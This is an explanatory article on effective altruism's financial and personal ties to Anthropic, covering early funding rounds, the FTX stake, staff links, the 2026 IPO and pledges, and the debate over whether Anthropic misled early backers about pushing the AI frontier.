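# Effective altruist backing for Anthropic and the dispute over whether it would push the AI frontier

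## What are effective altruism and the AI frontier, and how did Anthropic begin?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started it in 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are still the company's chief executive and president, respectively. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Much of Anthropic's early money and many of its first staff came from this movement and the community of AI safety researchers around it.

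Several of those early supporters say they understood that Anthropic would train powerful models to study them, but would not release anything more capable than the best models its rivals had already made public. Anthropic later became one of the leaders of the field, and some critics say it misled the people who helped it start. Some defenders answer that the company only ever spoke of staying at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models in existence, and that supporters mistook a general mood for a policy.

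### Effective altruism and AI risk

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, describes effective altruism as a philosophy that combines "compassion and care" with evidence in deciding how to do the most for others. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes that definition out of fairness before attacking the movement. In practice, effective altruists differ from other charitable people mostly in their willingness to compare causes and support the ones that compare best.

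Their main tool is expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome would be multiplied by the probability that it happens. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives then counts the same as saving a thousand people for certain. This reasoning can lead to odd conclusions. *Gods and Demons* (Hao, 2025), a chapter of the critical book *Empire of AI*, goes through a 2013 argument by William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, that a graduate might do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. Suppose the rich donor pays for two charity workers, each at an organisation ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. Together they do twenty times as much good as the graduate would have done there. If half of the graduate's good would have happened anyway, the graduate would have added only half as much, so the donor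 does forty times as much good. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary, though MacAskill thought them conservative. Among the people who acted on the argument was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later a large investor in Anthropic, who said MacAskill had talked him into it over lunch.

Effective altruists came to prioritize AI by similar reasoning. They look for problems that are large, that money or effort can help reduce, and that few other people are working on. In a 2018 talk, MacAskill named three: global health, factory farming, and existential risks, which are events that could destroy humanity. Existential risks count as very large because such an event would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small probability gives an enormous expected loss. These risks include pandemics, nuclear war, and AI that escapes human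 control.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a fairly standard version of the worry. Nobody knows how to train a very capable system to behave well reliably, and its makers may not be able to tell when it is behaving badly, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's mistakes. Competition makes this worse because companies or governments in a hurry may deploy systems before they have reason to trust them.

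Much of the movement's money for AI safety came through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that researches causes and directs donors' money to them. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky (who later married Daniela Amodei) founded in 2007. Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the recipients.

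Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began funding AI safety in 2015. It argues that the rewards for more capable AI come quickly and go to the companies at the frontier, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. Companies will therefore spend too little on safety if left alone, and philanthropists can fill the gap. Taken at face value, this argument applies to any company at the frontier, including one whose founders share the worry. Coefficient Giving also concedes that formal calculation is less helpful for goals like lowering the chance of a catastrophe, and that its staff then rely more on judgement, so calculation explains effective altruists' interest in AI much better than it explains any particular grant.

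Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research connected to the movement passed $100 million in 2021 and again in 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund supplied much of the increase. The improvement from OpenAI's GPT-2 language model to GPT-3 had persuaded many people that AI safety was urgent. Anthropic's founders, who had led the work on GPT-3, started the company just as this money was arriving.

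### Training a model and releasing it

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably as developers use more computation and data. A laboratory with enough money can therefore be fairly confident in advance that a larger training run will produce a better model.

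After training a model, a developer can keep it for its own researchers, lend it to a few partners, or sell access to everybody. Only models that outsiders can use count towards the public frontier. Anthropic, for example, trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, and by March 2023 Anthropic had started to deploy the model, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

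Suppose the best public model scores 80 on some test. A company that trains a model scoring 90 but doesn't release it leaves the public frontier unchanged. If it releases a model that scores 80, it matches a rival. Releasing the model that scores 90 would push the frontier, which the early supporters say they did not expect Anthropic to do.

Effective altruists worried that pushing the frontier would encourage racing, in which developers speed up and take less care because they fear being overtaken. A release shows rivals that a new ability is within reach, which makes spending on it easier to justify. Rivals may also lose customers and investors to the better product, which gives them a reason to release their own next model sooner, possibly by cutting testing. Keeping a model private weakens these pressures but probably does not remove them, because staff talk and change jobs, and a strong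 private model can help its owners build the next one. Even a release that only matches a rival's model may hurry that rival by taking away its lead.

When Anthropic published its views on AI safety in 2023, some readers worried that it was speeding up AI development. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter asked what the public release of Claude was for, since it seemed likely only to feed an arms race. The commenter added that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, Anthropic should say so. In another discussion, of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter thought that the two companies that professed to care most about safety, OpenAI and Anthropic, were speeding up progress by racing each other, and was "quite scared about that".

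It is hard to say how much any single release speeds up AI development, because rivals may already be going as fast as they can. But the people running the companies accept that the pressure is real. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company can make up for this by showing that careful practices are possible, which pulls competitors towards them. He calls this a race to the top. Someone could accept that both effects exist and still think that the acceleration outweighs the improvement in competitors' practices.

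### The split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its research director. He and his team produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. Towards the end of 2020, a group formed around him to start their own company, and he left OpenAI with his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues.

The usual explanation for the group's departure from OpenAI is concern about safety. Nolan (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites several former employees who say the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking AI safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Hao gives a similar account, in which Amodei took the danger of a catastrophe so seriously that he thought Altman's habits, including a lack of openness about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, could endanger humanity and were not just ordinary executive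 manoeuvres.

In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that also ran in To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin also write that the founders left over safety, but they add years of quarrels about power and credit, many of them with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. Amodei kept Brockman off the language model project. In 2018, he was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. At a later meeting, Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to complain to the board. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

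Hagey and Jin base this on interviews with unnamed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, some of whom presumably favored one side. Nolan's briefer account supports the general point, as some of her sources told her that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Hagey's reporting offers plenty of evidence for the safety explanation but also shows that the break went deeper than ideology, which seems a fair reading.

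The two explanations are also hard to separate. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can, to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. The disagreement was about safety and politics, but it must also have affected what he thought of Brockman as a colleague. And anyone who believes that AI could kill everybody has a safety reason to care whether his boss keeps his word. The row about Obama is harder to connect to safety.

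The mixture of motives bears on what the founders thought they were fixing. If the trouble at OpenAI was largely that the wrong people ran it, the obvious remedy was a company with better people in charge. Such a company would not necessarily have a rule about what it may release, though supporters could easily have hoped for both better leadership and a rule.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by building and selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, so he had a place for commerce in mind before Anthropic existed. Hagey and Jin's summary of the memo doesn't establish how good the products should be compared with other companies' products.

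### Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the initial public offering the largest in history. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50. The price then fell to close at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). NPR reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Nolan puts its market value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day.

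Anthropic is still legally a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure. The same day, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke to them.

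Anthropic's models are now among the strongest available to the public. Amodei writes of the company's "commercial lead", parts of which he says it has sometimes given up for its mission. Two months before the listing, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the danger of commercial racing and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

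## Who paid for Anthropic's early years, and on what terms?

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds. Most of the money came from people with ties to effective altruism, and most of it bought non-voting shares.

### Series A, May 2021

Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A on 28 May 2021, led by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Anthropic also listed Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and unnamed "others" as investors. The money was for research that needs a lot of computing power, aimed at large AI systems that people can steer and understand. Anthropic did not disclose how much each investor put in, what price they paid, whether their shares had votes, or whether any of them set conditions on releasing models.

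Tallinn had been paying for work on AI risk for years when Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language retelling of a *Forbes* story about how Anthropic made him a billionaire. SCAI's conference profile *Jaan TALLINN* (2023) lists him as a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and of the Future of Life Institute, and as a board member of the Center for AI Safety. Judging by that list, his tie to effective altruism is more a shared cause than membership of the movement. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he has also invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, including the AI company DeepMind, and quotes his hope to "displace money that doesn't care".

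Moskovitz's connection is much more direct, since he and Cari Tuna were the main donors behind Open Philanthropy. But he joined the round as an investor, so he got shares that could rise in value, whereas a grant from Open Philanthropy would have been a gift. He later had to decide what to do with the gain.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit since renamed Polaris Ventures, also belongs on the effective altruist side. It made grants for work on long-term risks from AI. It is less clear whether McClave was an effective altruist. Anthropic named him in both rounds without describing him, and investing alongside effective altruists doesn't show that he was one. Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was not part of the movement.

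Three of the five named investors, including the one who led the round, had clear links to effective altruism or to groups working on existential risk. The share of the $124 million they supplied is unknown. The announcement names no venture capital firm, though such firms usually provide the money at this stage. Some years later, Tallinn guessed that the founders did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in the company's early strategy.

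### Series B, 2022

Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round, the Series B, almost five times as much as in its first. It had about 40 staff at the time, so the round came to about $14.5 million per employee, and very little of that can have been meant for salaries. Anthropic said it would build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of models that take a great deal of computation to train.

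Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the round. The other named investors were Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Ellison helped run Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Singh was FTX's head of engineering. All three were effective altruists, and Bankman-Fried was by then one of the movement's largest donors. Anthropic didn't name Moskovitz or Schmidt, although its wording does not rule out other investors.

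People often confuse the two rounds. When a critic described Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the company's first investors, Tallinn corrected him, saying that FTX had no part in the initial round and bought about $500 million of non-voting shares later, when Anthropic was already well on its way. Non-voting shares carry the same claim on the company's value as ordinary shares, but their owners can't vote on directors or other shareholder matters. Tallinn's remark implies, without stating, that the Series A shares had votes.

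The $500 million is Tallinn's round figure, and Anthropic's announcement does not break down the total. If he is right, about 86% of the Series B ($500 million of $580 million) came with no votes, as did about 71% of the two rounds combined ($500 million of $704 million). At most, the remaining $204 million bought voting shares. It is unclear whether the $500 million includes Ellison's and Singh's investments. If it does not, people from FTX supplied an even larger part of the round.

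The largest early backer therefore had the least formal influence per dollar invested. He may have accepted non-voting shares willingly, perhaps for a better price or because he trusted the managers, but neither the price nor the reasoning behind the arrangement is public.

### The sale of the FTX stake

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. The Anthropic shares passed to the bankruptcy estate, which had to sell FTX's remaining assets to repay its creditors.

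FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in two rounds for roughly $1.3 billion in all. Filings in the bankruptcy case show that in March 2024 it agreed to sell about two-thirds of them at $30 each, for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity also bought shares. The estate sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the whole holding at roughly 8% of Anthropic, but Augment, which deals in private companies' shares, is a weak source here. It gives $884 million as the price of the entire holding and dates FTX's investment to 2021, a year too early.

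The sale was a good result for the creditors, bringing in more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. Waiting would have been far better, but a bankruptcy estate can't easily ask creditors to wait several years on the chance that its shares will rise in value. Anthropic split its common shares ten for one in September 2026, so a price of $30 a share in 2024 equals $3 after the split. At November's offer price of $83, the shares the estate had sold for $1.3 billion were worth about $37 billion, nearly 28 times what the buyers had paid.

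None of that went to effective altruist causes. If FTX had been solvent, its founder's stake might have become one of the movement's largest sources of money ever. Instead, by mid-2024, ordinary financial institutions held well over half of what early backers had bought.

### What Moskovitz and Tallinn did with their shares

A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit, and the article doesn't give the stake's size. The transfer addresses the worry that Moskovitz had a private financial interest in Anthropic's success, but it doesn't remove the interest altogether, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

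Tallinn's policy has been to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He has acknowledged that the difficulty of selling shares in a private company is a major practical problem. If dangerous AI arrives soon, the money may come too late to help. His grants grew in the meantime. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for his giving, went from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn said those figures left out about half of his philanthropy. Now that the shares trade publicly, they should be much easier to sell.

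The size of his Anthropic stake is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, estimates it at $2 billion to $6 billion or more, but the site is a weak source. Any such estimate also depends heavily on the date of the valuation used, because investors' valuation of Anthropic rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026. *Forbes* says Anthropic made him a billionaire, which is better evidence that the stake is large but doesn't narrow the range much.

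Anthropic's early backers do not seem to have cashed out in the IPO. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that existing shareholders received about $2 billion from selling stock in the offering. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares, worth some $280 million. Together the founders sold about $1.96 billion of the $2 billion, so the early backers could have sold little, if anything.

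### Amazon, Google and venture capital

The early money soon became a small part of Anthropic's funding. Amazon began investing in 2023 and put in about $8 billion in instalments, according to Fortune (2026), which is more than eleven times the Series A and Series B combined. In March 2025, Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $3.5 billion round that valued the company at $61.5 billion. That round alone was five times the size of the first two together.

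Larger sums came within a year. Fortune reports the commitments from Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. Augment repeats the figures Anthropic announced for its two big private rounds of 2026, Series G and Series H.

| When | Source of the money | Amount | Multiple of the early $704 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Amazon, in instalments | About $8 billion | 11 |
| March 2025 | Round led by Lightspeed | $3.5 billion | 5 |
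| Late 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia (commitments) | $15 billion | 21 |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | 43 |
| April 2026 | Google (commitment) | Up to $40 billion | 57 |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | 92 |
| November 2026 | Public offering and private share sale | Nearly $120 billion | 170 |

The rows should not be added up, because some overlap and some include money that was only promised conditionally. Series H included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, and Google's $40 billion was $10 billion at once and the rest only if Anthropic met certain milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a cleaner total from the company's registration statement, which shows that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026. The early $704 million was 0.5% of that. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the November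 sales after fees, and adding that to the total lowers the early backers' share to less than 0.3%.

This measures only the cash. Early investors buy at low prices, so their share of the ownership should be larger than their share of the money, and $124 million in 2021 may have mattered more to the company's survival than $10 billion did in 2026. Still, by the time Anthropic was competing for the lead in AI, it did not depend on effective altruists for funds. If they had threatened to withhold further investment, the company could have raised many times as much from others.

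Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares after the listing and Google held 13.4%, according to Zinner. Both of these companies, Anthropic's biggest corporate backers, have non-voting shares, as did FTX, its biggest effective altruist backer. Anthropic calls these shares Class N stock in its registration statement and says their holders are mainly strategic business partners.

The venture firms each own much less. The two best-known holdings, Menlo's and Lightspeed's, are worth $25 billion each (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*), and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that each is under 2% of the company. Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and has a stake worth over $26 billion. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, none of which owns more than 5%.

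Valuations of the whole company in the days after the listing ranged from $1.1 trillion to $1.76 trillion, and differences in share price explain only part of that range. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the filing that there were about 16.9 billion fully diluted shares, a count that includes shares promised to staff and lenders but not yet issued. Adding the roughly 1.4 billion new shares from November and multiplying by $83 gives about $1.5 trillion, the figure AsiaOne gives. Quiroz-Gutierrez's $1.1 trillion, at $85 a share, implies only about 13 billion shares and probably leaves out those not yet issued. His estimate of $316 billion for Amazon's and Google's combined stakes fits the smaller count.

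### The pledges at the listing

All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg found that they held about 1.69 billion shares between them in September 2026, in nearly equal parts. At $83 a share, their holdings are worth $140 billion, and 80% of that is $112 billion, the figure AsiaOne reports for the pledge. The pledge is about 160 times what all the early backers together put into the company, and about fourteen times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed to charitable causes since 2014.

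Anthropic acknowledges in its own filing that the pledge is voluntary and not legally binding. Its value will move with the share price. There is some evidence that the giving has begun, because 4.6 million of the shares listed under Dario Amodei's name are in donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity where the donor permanently gives up the money but can recommend who receives it. Those shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price, or around 2% of his holding.

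In a separate commitment, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. Lichtenberg puts this at 846.8 million shares, or about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and named harm to workers from AI as one problem it could address. It ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

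The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving. This also lets it keep control of the shares until it gives them away, so for now the $70 billion is better understood as money set aside than as money donated.

Employees may add much more. Anthropic matches their gifts of shares with Class N stock, according to AsiaOne, although many of its 5,300 staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient Giving is one of the organisations best placed to direct such donations, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. But the founders and staff are free to choose other causes. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the day after the listing that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings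 programme for American children.

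## How did people move from effective altruism into Anthropic?

Some of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are family ties that predate the company. In 2016 Dario and Daniela Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky, who was Daniela's fiancé and led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Many other effective altruists also joined the company, and by 2025 some in the movement were complaining that Anthropic's leaders played down the connection.

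### Family and housemates

Dario Amodei cared about effective giving long before he shared that house. Daniela has said that he was a fan of GiveWell in about 2007 or 2008, just after Karnofsky founded it. Dario later wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. The pseudonymous critic burner2 (2025) collected these details in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, posted on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. According to burner2, Dario and another housemate, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while they lived with Karnofsky.

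Daniela also played a part in Open Philanthropy's origins. In a comment on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky's later announcement that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a commenter who is evidently Dustin Moskovitz thanks Daniela for "luring [Karnofsky] to San Francisco" for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their partnership began in 2011, a decade before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so he would not have needed an introduction to the founders.

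To Vima reports that Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder with whom Dario later fell out, often visited the house and became interested in some of the movement's ideas through Karnofsky. In an argument there in early 2016, Brockman said that the makers of AI should tell the whole country what was coming, while Dario and Karnofsky thought it would be wiser to tell the government first. Dario joined OpenAI in mid-2016, Karnofsky sat on its board from 2017 to 2021, and Daniela joined after marrying Karnofsky in 2017. Karnofsky was apparently still on the board when his wife and brother-in-law left to start a competitor.

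He was also still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in July 2023, two years after Anthropic's founding. He eventually left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and said he wanted to clear up confusion about his part in funding decisions. He no longer did much grantmaking, and he thought being "married to the President of a major AI company" made the confusion worse. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least at first.

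Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, which became public after he updated his LinkedIn profile. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that his title was "member of technical staff" and that he answered to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. His work included the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules tying its safeguards to how dangerous its models could be, and he later led work on the version released in February 2026. Karnofsky has pointed out that his marriage gave him a large financial stake in Anthropic, so nobody would have seen him as independent even if he had worked elsewhere.

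### The early staff

Nobody has published a survey or count of how many early Anthropic employees had links to effective altruism, and a precise count would be hard to produce because the movement overlaps so much with the AI safety community. The best general evidence is from Nolan, who writes in *Fortune* that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, also says that many early hires were effective altruists. He spent several weeks at the company when it had 160 employees, and saw some of them wearing merchandise from effective altruism conferences.

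In Sixth Street's *A conversation with Daniela Amodei, co-founder and president of Anthropic*, Amodei instead recalls the early staff's range of disciplines, including political science, ethics and biology. She studied literature herself. Her description is compatible with Nolan's account, since a biologist can also be an effective altruist, and what people studied is little evidence of why they joined.

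Many of the effective altruists who joined Anthropic had probably read that they ought to work for an AI company. According to Hao's *Gods and Demons*, online forums for effective altruism and AI safety encouraged readers to take jobs at the big laboratories, especially those that seemed to have too few people watching for danger, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Hao adds that the growth of the safety community in these years brought Anthropic more staff. Anthropic must have been an easy choice for people who accepted the forums' argument, because its founders already shared their worry about AI.

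There is more public evidence about individuals. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) lists several, including the co-founder Jack Clark, who has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, the movement's best known. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Counting Dario Amodei, at least three of the seven founders had signed the pledge or publicly called themselves effective altruists.

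Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on Claude's character, was the 67th person to sign the pledge. She is a philosopher who wrote her doctoral thesis on how ethics should deal with infinite quantities, which matters to people who try to add up all the good in a very long future. She was once married to William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can.

People were still moving to Anthropic years later. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019 and later led the team that investigated its main beliefs about AI. He left at the end of October 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should think and behave. Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was not sure the move was right. He thought the work suited him unusually well and would matter more as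 models became more capable than people, and he wanted to see from the inside the kind of company he had been writing about.

### What Anthropic gained

The ties gave Anthropic a supply of capable people who already saw its mission as a good reason to work there. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is the most vivid account, and it gives the gist of conversations from memory. Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, when Anthropic had about forty people. He was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the founder. In retrospect, Vendrov thinks he decided to join at that moment. He seems to have been won over by the chance to be near people who could affect how things went.

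A recruiter also asked Vendrov whether he would pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the founders had. (The founders' public pledge is 80%.) He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. At lunch once, someone remarked that everybody was there because of existential risk. There was an awkward pause after a teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. Worry about AI was evidently the expected reason for working there.

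Anthropic's pay has also suited people who want to give money away. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, an employee said the company matches donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half their shares, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could give $5 million and have Anthropic add $15 million, for a total of $20 million. A later employee with the same holding could give $2.5 million and have Anthropic match it, for a total of $5 million. Few of these people were making a financial sacrifice, at least by 2025, when another commenter put the usual offer to a mid-level engineer or researcher at about $550,000.

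The movement's early concern about AI also gave Anthropic credibility. Roose writes that for years nobody questioned whether its commitment to safety was genuine, partly because its leaders had been warning about AI for so long. Anthropic's founders started with the trust of the people they most wanted to hire, which a new company normally has to earn through its products or conduct.

### What the movement gained

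Effective altruists got access to one of the few companies able to build the technology they feared. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, was on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz was a non-voting board observer, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

Jobs probably brought more influence than those places did. Karnofsky led work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Askell and Carlsmith have helped shape how Claude behaves. An outside charity would find it very hard to affect either so directly. But this influence belongs to individuals who hold certain beliefs, and the movement has no headquarters to give them orders. They can also disagree with the company. Carlsmith thinks he is substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI escaping human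 control, and he puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more.

Carlsmith also says that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticize the company. Some of its staff might do more good at charities, in governments or at other AI companies. He calls this concentration of talent a real concern and says that he is "mostly just biting the bullet" by adding to it. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he negotiated the freedom to publish on anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

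### The Wired remarks

In March 2025 *Wired* ran a profile of Anthropic by Steven Levy, who asked about effective altruism. "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," Daniela Amodei told him. She said she didn't identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

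Two days later burner2 published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its title echoes the OpenAI board's complaint, when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, that he had not been consistently candid. burner2 listed the pledges, the shared house, Karnofsky's job and the early investors, and added that all three trustees who helped choose Anthropic's board at the time had ties to the movement. burner2 did not mind if the Amodeis rejected the label, but thought it was dishonest of them to suggest there were no strong ties, and saw this as a reason to trust them less when more was at stake.

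The best reply was that sharing a movement's views does not make someone a member. One commenter pointed out that the pledges were more than ten years old and that effective altruism was a very different community then. Plenty of people give to charity without joining anything, and at least one other early signer had since come to think the movement stupid. This is a good argument against treating Dario's signature as proof of what he believes now, but a weaker defense of his sister Daniela's claim not to be the expert. Another commenter found Daniela and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website, which said that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Several people thought it unfair to bring up the website, and one noted that marrying an expert doesn't make a person one. Still, Daniela had known Karnofsky since before he started working with Moskovitz, and she must have known far more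 about the movement than almost any reader of *Wired*.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist commented that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but much less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee thought the quotes were misleading on their own and would not have said them, but also thought it was hard for anyone to look good when a journalist picks out their most awkward sentences.

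Other defenders said that critics were making too much of two quotes, 44 words in all, in an article that told readers about the investors' links to the movement. burner2 answered that this information came from Levy, not Anthropic. The remarks were probably not a slip. Both Amodeis had rejected the label when they spoke to Roose in 2023, though they told him they were sympathetic to some of the movement's ideas. FTX had collapsed the year before, and many people in technology were dropping the label. Daniela has since compared herself to someone who agrees with parts of a political ideology but has no political affiliation. That is close to the 2023 answer, and there would have been much less to argue about if she had said it to *Wired*.

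Askell's remark is easier to defend, because Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Even if all of the forty or so people there in late 2022 had been effective altruists, they would make up less than 1% of the staff today. Transformer found that nearly 30 employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined, but still a tiny part of the company. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy.) Conference registrations surely miss most of the staff who share the movement's views, and a headcount doesn't reflect that a founder has more influence than a new salesperson.

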